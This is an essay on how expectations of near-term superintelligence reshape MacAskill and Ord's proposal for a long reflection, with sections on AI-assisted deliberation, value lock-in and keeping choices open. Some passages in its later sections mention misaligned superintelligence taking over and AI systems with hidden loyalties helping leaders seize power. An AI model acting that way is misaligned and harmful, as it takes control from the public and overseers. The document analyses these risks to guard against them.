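# How short AI timelines changed the idea of a long reflection

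## The original proposal and the arrival of short AI timelines

The long reflection is a proposal that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what a good future is, and only then take steps it cannot undo, such as settling other galaxies. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two Oxford philosophers who helped found effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and careers), put the idea forward between 2018 and 2022. It grew out of longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in people's decisions now.

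The proposal assumed that humanity could reach safety and then take its time. After 2022 many forecasters came to expect that AI would transform civilisation within years or a few decades, and supporters of the long reflection began to revise the idea.

### What MacAskill and Ord proposed

MacAskill's case for a long reflection starts from the likelihood of serious moral error. Wiblin and Harris (2018) introduced an interview with him using the example of Immanuel Kant, who was an early advocate of universal democracy but also thought that women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth. MacAskill thinks people today are extremely likely to hold views about as bad as Kant's, and to hold them about as confidently. If so, a civilisation that spread across the stars now would carry its moral mistakes with it.

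In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), MacAskill also said that a small mistake in moral theory could mean losing most of the value the future might have held. He compared hedonistic utilitarians, who want as much pleasant experience as possible, with preference utilitarians, who want people to get as much as possible of what they want. The two theories give much the same advice today, because what people want generally also makes them feel better. Without the limits of present technology, he argued, the best possible universe on one theory may look quite different from the best on the other.

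MacAskill proposed postponing the question of where society should be heading. "The key thing is to punt it," he said, and to reach a position in which people can think about it for as long as they need. He described to Wiblin and Harris a world with extinction risk close to zero, far more technological power and a much better understanding of nature, in which there might be "10 billion people, debating and working on these issues for 10,000 years". The plan could also appeal to people with different values, who disagree about the best future but might all agree that finding out comes first, and so could coordinate on that. When asked for his picture of utopia in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *William MacAskill*, he replied that nobody knows what it is and that we should aim for "an indirect one", the long reflection.

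Ord gave the idea its best-known form in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. *What is existential security?* sets out the three phases of his strategy for humanity in his own terms: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security is "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". It matters that the risk stays low because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough period.

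Once there, Ord wrote in a passage quoted in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), "we will have room to breathe". The purpose of the period is to reach "a final answer to the question of which is the best kind of future". In his view, if moral questions have true answers, people should look for them. If they do not, people should look for the answer on which they would converge under an ideal process of reflection. If reason cannot settle every dispute, they should find the future that best reconciles the remaining views. An endnote considers bargains that would divide the galaxies between worldviews.

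MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) then took the idea to a wider public. It describes a stable world, safe from calamity, in which people debate what a good life and a flourishing society would be.

### Seven features

The later revisions keep some parts of this picture and drop others, so it helps to give the parts names.

- Safety first: humanity brings the risk of extinction or permanent collapse down close to zero before the reflection starts.
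- Great length: the period lasts for centuries at the least, and possibly for a million years.
- A distinct phase: the reflection has a beginning and an end, with the struggle for safety before it and the building of the chosen future after it.
- Universal participation: humanity as a whole does the reflecting, and the outcome guides what humanity as a whole does.
- No irreversible steps: until the reflection has done its work, nobody commits the future to one vision. MacAskill's standing example of such a commitment is spreading to the stars.
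- Improvement through thought: careful, well-informed reasoning makes moral views better and, in some statements of the idea, brings them closer together.
- Deferred inquiry: the main work on what is good can wait until the danger has passed.

Ord and MacAskill held some of these more firmly than others. They meant the ban on irreversible steps to cover only those that might turn out to be enormous mistakes. Ord wrote that life and progress in most areas would continue, and that people would need to be confident only in the broad shape of their aim before each bold step.

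The proposal was vaguest about who would take part. In *Reading List Preview*, the blogger asked who Ord's "we" was. Ord had compared the long reflection with the Renaissance, but as the blogger observed, most people alive at the time took no part in the Renaissance, which was the work of a comparatively small group of artists and scholars. The blogger also worried that if those who reflect come to think that others disagree only because they have not reflected enough, they may stop giving those others any weight. MacAskill's ten billion debaters seem to include everybody, but neither he nor Ord explained how everybody would come to join in.

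MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that if there is a correct moral view, he would hope that very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that a correct view exists. As a fallback, he suggested giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. He thought this would turn out pretty well, but that it would be a poor way of finding the right answer if many people failed to see it.

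Of the proposal's features, Ord was most explicit about deferring inquiry. "We don't need to solve everything," he said in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast about his book, and he included the fundamental nature of goodness among the questions that could wait. He saw the present task as avoiding the futures that are clearly among the worst. In the book, he allowed that some ethical questions might be so urgent that people would have to work on them alongside the search for safety.

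### What the thousands of years meant

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* lists four proposed lengths, ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" through "perhaps tens of thousands of years" to a million years. Much of the spread comes from MacAskill, who spoke of 10,000 years in January 2018 and of perhaps a million that September. He raised the figure a hundredfold in eight months with no new evidence, which suggests that he was not estimating how long the reflection would take.

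MacAskill's numbers are better read as the amount of delay humanity could accept. His interviewer at the Future of Life Institute had raised "astronomical waste", the concern that each year of delay leaves vast resources unused. MacAskill replied that even a million years is "very little time indeed" on a cosmic scale. Earth should stay habitable for another half a billion to a billion years, and on his figures the stars will burn for a hundred trillion, which is a hundred million times longer than that delay. He likened ten thousand years of thought to the few minutes a person might spend reflecting before choosing a career. Ord's wording is similar. He called it unclear how long the period would need to be and guessed that it would be "worth spending centuries (or more)" before any major irreversible change.

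The proposal was also partly a forecast of how long moral progress would take. MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that ethics is very hard and that most of the time philosophers make very little progress. Ten billion people working for ten thousand years would contribute a hundred trillion years of labour, far more than anyone would set aside for a problem they expected to solve quickly.

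The two readings have different implications when time is short. If the millennia were the most time people should be willing to spend, then a faster reflection of equal quality is better, even for supporters of a long one. If they were an estimate of how long people need to argue, live with the results and change their minds, then a short reflection may be something different and worse.

### How the forecasts moved

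AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some threshold, and different forecasts use different thresholds. Transformative AI is AI that could dramatically change civilisation, for instance by greatly speeding up technological progress. Many people also use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for AI that roughly matches human ability across domains. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in all domains. An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. The possibility of one is the main reason some forecasters expect superintelligence to arrive soon after transformative AI.

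Both philosophers had considered that AGI might arrive early. Ord has since recalled that he hesitated to start *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close for a book to matter. In 2018 MacAskill judged a sudden leap to AGI "relatively unlikely" but the most frightening case, since it could give very few people enormous power and let their idiosyncratic preferences decide the long-run future. He was more hopeful about development that took many decades, with society adapting along the way. Even so, he thought a well-orchestrated long reflection was very unlikely, because billions of people in many nations seldom coordinate so carefully. He cited the eradication of smallpox as a rare success.

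More informed people came to think that AGI would probably arrive early. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Ord reports that figure in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought. The essay also cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that a "short" timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and that many of the people known for long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

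MacAskill's view shifted too. In 2018 he treated the sudden arrival of advanced AI as the unlikely bad case. By the time of a later interview with Wiblin, he had spent a year working with colleagues at the research organisation Forethought on proposals for getting the world safely through the transition to superintelligence. In another conversation he talked about AI compressing a century of change into a decade, and complained that the companies trying to build AGI had no vision of how humans and trillions of AI systems would live together.

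Forecasts from 2026 still differ by about fifteen years. In the table below, the figures for named individuals come from Ord's essay, and the Metaculus date comes from the site's list of AGI questions as of July 2026.

| Forecaster | What they are dating | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
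| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work | 2032 |
| Metaculus users | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

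Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Erdil forecasts when remote work will be fully automated, while Ord forecasts when AI will have a certain power over the world and over the pace of research, a definition he calls loose. Ord notes that people use the same terms differently, which makes their dates hard to compare. Kokotajlo and Erdil have also moved closer together since 2023, as Kokotajlo's forecast has shifted later and Erdil's earlier.

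The disagreement also looks smaller when the full range of each forecast is considered. Kokotajlo's single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the threshold will be crossed by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In the essay, Ord warns against reducing such a distribution to one year and argues that everyone should plan for the full range instead of holding short or long timelines.

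Even Ord's full range of AI timelines is a problem for the long reflection. He is much more cautious than Kokotajlo, yet he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. His 80% interval ends a hundred years from now, and the shortest reflection he has proposed would last for centuries.

### No place to start

Ord's route to safety was deliberately slow. It relied on better treaties, inspections for biological weapons, scientists going into government, and a change in common-sense morality so that people take the distant future seriously. In his conversation with the Future of Life Institute, he cited the environment as an encouraging precedent. It hardly counted as a moral question in the 1950s, but within ten years of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, all but one of the English-speaking countries had a cabinet post for it. That was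 quick for moral change, though it still took longer than Kokotajlo's current median estimate of the time until AI matches top experts.

Ord did not expect to gain time by holding technology back, and he advised against trying. He argued that if one country held off, others might go ahead and create a similar risk, and that the few people who cared about the long-term future would waste their energy on the effort and annoy those they hoped to persuade. He thought it better to improve humanity's wisdom, meaning its ability to make sensible decisions together. That advice fits a world in which wisdom has a century or so to catch up with technology.

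The original proposal already included AI. In MacAskill's version, powerful AI arrived before the reflection, and obedient systems ran the economy. He warned against telling such systems to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted them to produce arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people made the judgements themselves and handed over decisions gradually, if at all. His picture depended on a pause after powerful AI arrived, when humanity would have capable, controlled machines and no pressure to decide what they were ultimately for.

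Short timelines put that pause in doubt. Whoever builds a superintelligence has to decide at the time, with rivals close behind, what goals to give it and who will be in charge of it. Governments would need to settle what the systems may do, who shares in the power and wealth they create, and before long who may send them into space. Several of these choices may be very hard to reverse, and some writers think they could stay fixed almost permanently. Safety may require some of these choices, because one way to keep an AI from acting badly is to settle what it should value, which is much of what the long reflection was supposed to find out.

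So deferring the hard questions and putting safety first, which fitted together well in 2020, conflict when superintelligence comes early. To become safe, people may have to answer those questions in a hurry, with the moral understanding they happen to have in the 2030s.

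## Compressing the reflection with AI help

The AI systems that may leave people little time for a long reflection could also do much of the thinking. If many of them worked quickly and well, a reflection that MacAskill imagined lasting ten thousand years might take a few years or less, and people could still work out what they want before making irreversible choices.

The shortest version of the idea appears in a footnote to Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), which mentions recent private discussion that took seriously a reflection lasting "just weeks". The people involved also doubted that clock time was a useful measure of its length, because very fast AI systems would probably do most of the thinking. Aldred did not name them or give more of their reasoning. The footnote is evidence that some people close to the subject were considering a reflection of weeks, but it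 does not show that one would work.

### Clock time and cognitive work

If what matters is the amount of thinking done, the reflection does not have to take thousands of years. Ten billion AI copies, each thinking a thousand times as fast as a person, could do the work of MacAskill's ten billion debaters in ten years instead of ten thousand. Doing it in four weeks would take about 1.3 trillion such copies, and nobody knows whether there would be enough computing power for that.

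A short reflection would also be easier to protect. Rival countries and companies would give up much less by agreeing to hold back from irreversible steps for a year or two than for centuries.

AI might make the thinking better as well as faster. Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas* (2024), a list of projects for a world where transformative AI arrives within about ten years, gave three reasons. First, people might become more confident that an AI system wants to find and report the truth than they can be about another person, though Finnveden thought this could require significant progress on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Second, cheap AI labour would allow far more thorough investigations. Third, society tends to agree where the evidence is overwhelming, and AI could produce such evidence on much harder questions.

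His third reason is that researchers can control what an AI system has seen. They can test different ways of reasoning on questions whose answers the system hasn't seen, then apply the ones that work to questions where nobody knows the answer. Finnveden hoped this would help in philosophy, though a method that predicts elections well may not work in ethics.

AI help could also matter if no organised reflection ever takes place. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned that without a long reflection after the arrival of strong AI, whatever values are "lying around" may spread into the future. They proposed a research area called value clarification, which would build AI systems able to do moral philosophy, write original papers and point out inconsistencies in ethical views. They hoped this would improve the available moral ideas before anyone locked them in.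 They gave value clarification rough ratings, with the top rating for importance and neglectedness and the lowest for tractability.

### How it would work

Deciding which AI systems deserve moral consideration, a question that Finnveden lists among the urgent ones, would start with collecting people's existing views. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system that could do this for groups of 3 to 300. It would hold a short private conversation with each person, do background research, map the main considerations and disagreements, and identify the people whose input is most likely to change that map.

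Many AI copies would then work on the arguments, some writing the best case that a mind needs a living body to suffer, others the best case that it does not, and others attacking both. Finnveden suggests training AI to pass "ideological Turing tests", which means stating a view so well that its supporters cannot tell an outsider wrote it. A position would then no longer need clever advocates to get a fair hearing. AI could also search a person's beliefs for contradictions. It might point out that she wants to protect crabs because they avoid injury, but gives no weight to a machine that does the same.

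The next step is to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. Two people may disagree about rights for AI systems only because one of them expects the systems to outvote humans within a decade. Forecasting might help settle whether that will happen. Finnveden argued in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that AI could teach people about the empirical reasons for their moral disagreements, so that they can choose which intuitions to trust. It could also forecast which ways of deliberating are likely to go wrong.

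AI systems would also estimate what each policy would do. One of Forethought's proposed tools, "scenario planning on tap", would let people explore the likely results of different courses of action. To weigh these results, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest an automated moral parliament, in which AI sub-agents propose decisions that reflect the ethical beliefs of different stakeholders. A sub-agent that is unsure can ask a human.

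Then the question goes back to people. Each person gets a briefing suited to what they know, and can ask questions and object. In Forethought's facilitation sketch, the system proposes a statement or a next step, people approve it or complain, and the system tries again, going deeper when the decision matters more. A society could repeat this loop many times. People would make the final decision, which meets MacAskill's condition that AI should supply arguments and leave the judgement to humans. The whole process depends on whether people can trust AI advice about values.

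### What speeds up and what may not

AI can clearly speed up reading the literature, drafting and criticising arguments, translating, and modelling policies, but it is less clear how much it can speed up philosophy. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out that AI is good at writing code partly because developers can easily find out what works. Forecasts can also be checked against what happens. But people are poor judges, in the moment, of whether a philosophical explanation has clarified something or only feels satisfying. Developers can ask humans to rate the arguments, but that gets disproportionately expensive as AI takes over the rest of the work. So a reflection made up largely of philosophy may need more slow human checking than a software project.

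Forecasting has a similar limit. For tomorrow's news, Finnveden expects AI systems to write, answer and mark huge numbers of practice questions. For events up to a year away, they can learn which kinds of reasoning tend to succeed. Beyond a year, they would have no record of right answers to train on and would have to rely on human feedback. He suggests training a model only on data from more than 3, 30 or even 300 years ago and checking its long-range predictions against what happened. If that worked, people could spend less time waiting to see how a policy turns out. It would help least with unprecedented arrangements, such as a society in which people share power with AI systems.

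People may not change their minds much faster than they do now, though some evidence is encouraging. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Enríquez in which an AI system prompted people to spell out the arguments for their own views, without adding outside information. Their positions became less extreme and their behaviour more cross-partisan. But milder views are not necessarily better, and a reflection would need changes that last. One reader of Aldred's list commented that many of its topics are impossible for most humans to understand fully, perhaps even with AI assistance. If that is right, faster AI would produce arguments that most voters could not assess.

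Public deliberation also needs institutions that people trust. Finnveden notes that trust and reputation can take a long time to build. Aldred recommends studying how the US Constitution, the United Nations and major treaties came about, including how long each took, to help people judge when to start building institutions for the reflection.

Learning what it is like to live under an arrangement also takes time. A new way of raising children, for example, shows its full effects only when the children are adults, and simulation can replace that wait only if people are willing to rely on it.

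The hardest problem is that how moral progress happens is poorly understood. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists human weaknesses that look hard to fix even with AI assistance. Its main hope is that humans have somehow made progress on them over a very long period, for reasons it treats as mysterious. It is hard to tell which parts of the process can safely run faster without knowing what produced the progress.

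### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the slow parts. Suppose a reflection takes *W* years of work at human speed, a share *h* of the work has to stay at human speed, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast. Then:

total time = *W* × (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

Computer engineers know this relationship as Amdahl's law.

Suppose the reflection would take people 10,000 years on their own, and AI works 1,000 times faster. If 5% of the work must run at human speed, people need 500 years for their part and AI needs 9.5 years for the rest, so the reflection takes about 510 years. Even instant AI would shorten this by only 9.5 years. If only 0.1% must run at human speed, people and AI need about ten years each, for a total of about 20 years.

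Four weeks is much harder to reach. That is about 0.0008% of 10,000 years, so people could do at most that share of the work, even if AI took no time at all. With a thousandfold speed-up, the AI's part alone would take about ten years. To finish in four weeks, AI would have to work more than 130,000 times as fast as people. If people and AI each got two weeks, AI would have to work about 260,000 times as fast.

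These results assume that everything happens one step at a time, which makes the human part look slower than it has to be. If the 500 years consist of separate discussions, a thousand assemblies meeting at the same time could finish them in six months. A hundred cities could also try a hundred different ways of living over the same 20 years, although no city would get 20 years of experience any sooner. The minimum time is the length of the longest chain of human steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Three 20-year trials, each designed using the results of the last, take 60 years however fast the AI is.

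People can also deliberate while AI systems work. If the two parts overlapped completely, the 20-year reflection would take about ten.

The amount of human work may also change. Clear explanations could save people time, and good forecasts could replace some trials, but AI could raise new questions faster than people can deal with them. The starting figure of 10,000 years is only an illustration. If the whole task needed 100 years of work at human speed and 5% of it were reserved for people, it would take about five years.

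So on favourable assumptions, a reflection of a few years or decades is plausible. A reflection of weeks is plausible only if people have very little to do, or can do nearly all of it at the same time. Most of the uncertainty is about people, so a better estimate of AI speed would not remove it.

### Tools that people have proposed

In 2024, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that AI tools for wisdom, cooperation and reflection deserve more priority. He thought they could help humanity reach good reflective governance, his term for steering society while continually examining and correcting the aims. Two of the capabilities he most wanted were automated negotiation, in which AI would learn what each party wants and bargain on its behalf, and AI that identifies wise actions or makes progress in philosophy. He also wanted AI systems trustworthy enough to confirm facts about confidential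 information without revealing it. He gave personal assistants less priority because he expected companies to build them anyway.

Cotton-Barratt preferred tools that make many people smarter and better at coordinating over a single system that takes control. Even if no agreement can include all eight billion people, he thought, one among 100,000 is better than one among 100. People might still choose to hand decisions to AI later, but they would do so after a period of reflection rather than by accident. More tentatively, he suggested teaching AI systems to reflect on morality, as a backup in case they end up in control.

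Finnveden proposed organisations as well as software. One is a research group that would use the best available AI to investigate important topics and, like the charity evaluator GiveWell, publish its reasoning for others to check. Another is a non-partisan government agency, modelled on the US Congressional Budget Office, that would use AI to advise on policy. He feared that governments might otherwise depend on advice from AI companies or partisan officials. He wanted such bodies to start early, because people may find it easier to accept a method before they know which side it will favour.

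Forethought has since described a whole set of tools. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes "reflection scaffolding", a Socratic coach that helps people understand themselves and deal with difficult situations. An earlier instalment, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), concentrates on tools that help the public judge what to believe. Forethought's writing from 2024 to 2026 suggests that several of these tools exist in an early form:

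| Tool | Use in a reflection | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Finds where a group agrees and proposes next steps | The Habermas Machine (2024), an AI mediator, and facilitation services such as Chord | Reliable maps of any live debate |
| AI forecasting | Predicts what a policy would do | Forecasting bots and a bot-only contest on Metaculus | A good way to check forecasts more than a year ahead |
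| Community notes | Adds context to misleading claims | AI-written notes on X, which human raters still have to approve | Use across the rest of the internet |
| Reliability tracking | Shows how often a public figure has been right | Early prototypes | Wide use and public trust |
| Automated negotiation | Finds deals between people with different aims | Small experiments with current models | Security for high stakes, and AI delegates that serve a person's deeper interests |
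| Automated arbitration | Settles disputes cheaply | Basic versions of the main steps | Neutrality that outsiders can verify |

Researchers are also building tools for public debate. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an assistant by Karacapilidis and colleagues that checks facts, summarises feedback, finds contradictions and helps citizens build arguments.

None of these tools runs the whole process, and few AI products help a person think about one question for months. *Reflective Computing* (2026) examined twelve AI systems and found that only one supported reflection over time. The researchers chose the twelve as examples of AI for decisions and writing, so the result shows that ordinary AI assistants rarely do this but is weak evidence about tools designed for reflection.

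Some uses are expensive. Forethought estimated in December 2025 that marking misleading rhetoric in everything a person reads could take about 3 million tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) per hour of reading. At prices then, that meant at least a dollar an hour, and perhaps hundreds with the best models. The cost is easier to justify for a document that thousands of people will read.

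In April 2026, Forethought judged that developers could already build several very useful tools with existing models, but that nobody had yet done the work. Once AI systems do most research and development, anyone with enough computing power may be able to build strong versions of these tools quickly. The remaining obstacles would be the cost of computing power, public trust, and the difficulty of telling good philosophical work from bad.

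Forethought therefore recommends starting now on work that more AI labour may not speed up, such as collecting human judgements about wise decisions and recording how researchers discuss their problems. The same applies to the part of the worked example that happens at human speed. If people need ten years to build trust in an institution or try out a way of living, they can begin before the fast AI systems arrive.

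## Keeping options open before superintelligence

Laws and treaties also take years to prepare. Even a society with excellent AI advisers could find that someone had already settled the main questions, for example by taking over the government or claiming most of the solar system's resources. MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that people need to protect such choices before superintelligence arrives, because a safe period for doing so may never come.

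They keep part of Ord's plan. People can still leave most questions about the best future until later, but they have to do some work during the dangerous years so that those choices remain open.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Scientists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would end in 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

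MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology would speed up while human thought would not. If both sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. They compare the mismatch to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after its maker announced the trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice.

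Their case for expecting such a speed-up starts from research effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, they estimated that the total thinking done by AI was growing about 25-fold a year, so once AI does as much research as people do, the total would grow at something like AI's rate. To work out what this means for technology, they use a standard model from growth economics:

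growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β at 2.4, because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In this model, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. Even in their conservative scenario, it grows about ten million-fold, which gives more than 300 years of progress.

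The argument is weakest in moving from AI thinking to new technology. The model treats AI thinking as a full substitute for human research, but laboratories need equipment and some drug trials cannot go faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that technology would advance more slowly than the model predicts, but still expect a century's worth of progress in under ten years. The case for preserving options could hold even with a much smaller speed-up. If technology moved only three times as fast as usual, governments would still face thirty years' worth of new problems in a decade.

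### What can wait for AI help

A sceptic might reply that people only need to solve alignment, because misaligned superintelligence would take over and make other preparations pointless, while aligned superintelligence could solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is right for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand today, for example, will add little once AI does it far faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, both of which will probably come late.

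Some problems will arise before superintelligence can help solve them. Someone might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and they would control any superintelligence built there later.

Other problems come late but are easier to deal with early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The officials in office when superintelligence arrives may have years left to serve.

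Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first, because the winner would have little reason to make them. The United States and China could agree today that whichever of them gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth the same on average as a 20% chance of all of them, but most governments would much prefer the guarantee.

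MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument divides many issues into a part that can wait and a part that cannot:

| Issue | Can wait for better advice | Needs work beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Space | How to divide other star systems | An agreement not to claim them yet |
| AI systems that may be conscious | A full account of their rights | Early work on institutions, and avoiding permanent laws |
| Political power | The best constitution for a world with superintelligence | Limits on using AI to seize a state |
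| AI advice | Much of the analysis | Secure access for officials, and practice in using it |

### How a choice could become permanent

People have always tried to make their values last, and they have usually failed. MacAskill explains why this might change in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The title refers to effects that could easily have gone another way, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably make the future better or worse. This includes cases where rulers could change their minds but never do. He describes seven mechanisms, of which four give people more control over the future and three remove things that have disrupted such control in the past.

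The most direct way to lock in a political system is a constitution enforced by AI. Those in power train an AGI to understand the document and aim to enforce it, then give it authority over the police and the army. They store copies of the AGI in several places and sometimes reload the original to check that the working systems have not drifted. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's military AI obeyed it. Both schemes depend on very precise alignment, because an AI that was only roughly aligned might enforce a mistaken reading forever. The treaty also needs much better methods for seeing what goals an AI system has. The drafters could include a way to amend the text. If they did not, and alignment worked, it is hard to see what inside the system would end it.

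Death has limited how long any ruler's values last. MacAskill imagines Stalin avoiding this limit by uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Immortality would mainly prolong an existing dictatorship. Without dictatorial control, living longer would do much less to preserve a ruler's values, because rulers can lose power while they are alive and people change their minds over decades.

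Designing new minds could preserve values from one generation to the next. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, and somebody will choose what they want. If moral progress depends on young people who do not inherit their parents' views, choosing each generation's values could end it, even in a democracy. This is one of the more worrying ways values could become locked in, because it doesn't require a dictator and AI companies already shape how their systems behave. The effect would be weaker if many designers with different aims competed, or if they built minds that question their own values.

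People may also develop technology to modify their own minds. A believer could make her faith immune to evidence, perhaps under pressure from her community. However, this technology will probably come late. Fixed beliefs also shape the long-run future only if the people who hold them keep power, which may be harder for people who cannot learn from evidence.

New inventions have often upset existing powers, and that would stop once there was almost nothing left to discover. Better forecasting would also save rulers from many mistakes. But religions and political movements can spread without new technology, so other sources of change would remain.

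A single world power would have no rivals pushing it to change. MacAskill allows that a dictator might reflect at length or give up power, but thinks reflection is less likely when nobody can make the ruler listen to opposing arguments. Historically, the best reason to doubt that such a regime would last was that rulers depend on supporters, who can desert them. An army of loyal machines would remove much of that dependence, so a lasting dictatorship is a more serious threat than past dictatorships suggest.

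The final mechanism is a lasting advantage for defenders. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. Between stars, distance would help defenders, and a cloud of dust might destroy attackers travelling near the speed of light, though MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard analysis of the question. A defensive advantage would also do more to fix who owns the stars than what the owners value.

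A government that can secure itself for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, so it does not need the means of permanent control at the start. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten periods, each twice as long as the last, add up to more than 10,000 years. If the regime has a 90% chance of surviving each period, it has about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. At 99% per period, the chance is about 90%. The argument therefore depends on whether rulers become more reliable at holding power as the periods get longer.

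The evidence for this is thin. Holden Karnofsky, who made a similar argument on his blog Cold Takes, called his own main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is not confident either. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### What waiting is worth

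A made-up example shows when it is better to keep a choice open. One of two policies is worth 100 and the other 10, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing now gives an even chance of either, so it is worth 55 on average. If better informed people would later choose correctly 90% of the time, their choice would be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 on average.

Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 36 if it stays open. But someone may seize power or claim the resources in the meantime. If losing the option yields 10, and *p* is the chance that it survives, waiting is worth 91*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which exceeds 55 only when *p* is above about 56%.

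With these payoffs, waiting is better when the chance that the option survives, multiplied by the chance of choosing well later, is greater than the chance of choosing well now. If people can already pick the better policy 70% of the time, the option needs a 78% chance of surviving for waiting to be better. If later advice is no better than a coin toss, waiting never helps.

By the same calculation, waiting stops being worthwhile after about five and a half years if the chance of losing the option is 10% a year, and after 29 years if it is 2%. Lowering the yearly risk therefore allows more time for reflection, but a reflection lasting centuries would need that risk to be close to zero. Ord made the same point about existential risk.

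If an outsider takes over the decision and picks one of the two policies at random, people who waited still get 55 on average and lose nothing by waiting. The case for choosing now is strongest when whoever takes over the decision is likely to choose badly.

### Four ways to keep choices open

MacAskill proposes four kinds of measure in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He warns that he has not examined them deeply and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

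The first aim is to prevent autocracy after advanced AI. Leaders could seize power using AI systems that are loyal to them personally, systems with hidden loyalties, or exclusive access to powerful tools for planning a coup. MacAskill suggests requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and testing that it does. Governments could also buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of the state oversee it. These are among the strongest proposals, because a government can adopt many of them alone and most citizens would benefit. Stopping foreign autocracies from dominating is harder. Speeding up AI in democracies might help, but it could also contribute to an arms race.

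MacAskill would also delay decisions about space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured even a small part of it could outgrow all the others without a war. Governments could agree to restrictions that take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement for any claim beyond the solar system. This requirement may be easy to add now, while almost nobody expects to need it. But MacAskill thinks the world will probably not choose to delay.

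Third, new laws and global institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". MacAskill suggests a period such as 20 years, or a limit based on how much computation has taken place. If the world's computing grew 2.5-fold a year, a limit equal to 20 years of computation at the starting rate would be reached in a little over three years.

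MacAskill's example is Intelsat, which countries set up under interim agreements to build the first global network of communications satellites. Negotiations on permanent agreements began after five years, and the agreements came into force four years later. He says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, presumably because they hoped for better terms later.

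However, an expiry date can favour one side. Suppose that the United States and China agree not to claim resources in space for 20 years. They are about equally strong when they sign, but by the nineteenth year one of them has ten times the other's launch capacity. It can refuse to renew, wait a year and take the best asteroids. The agreement has kept the peace for 20 years, but it ends just when the weaker country needs its protection.

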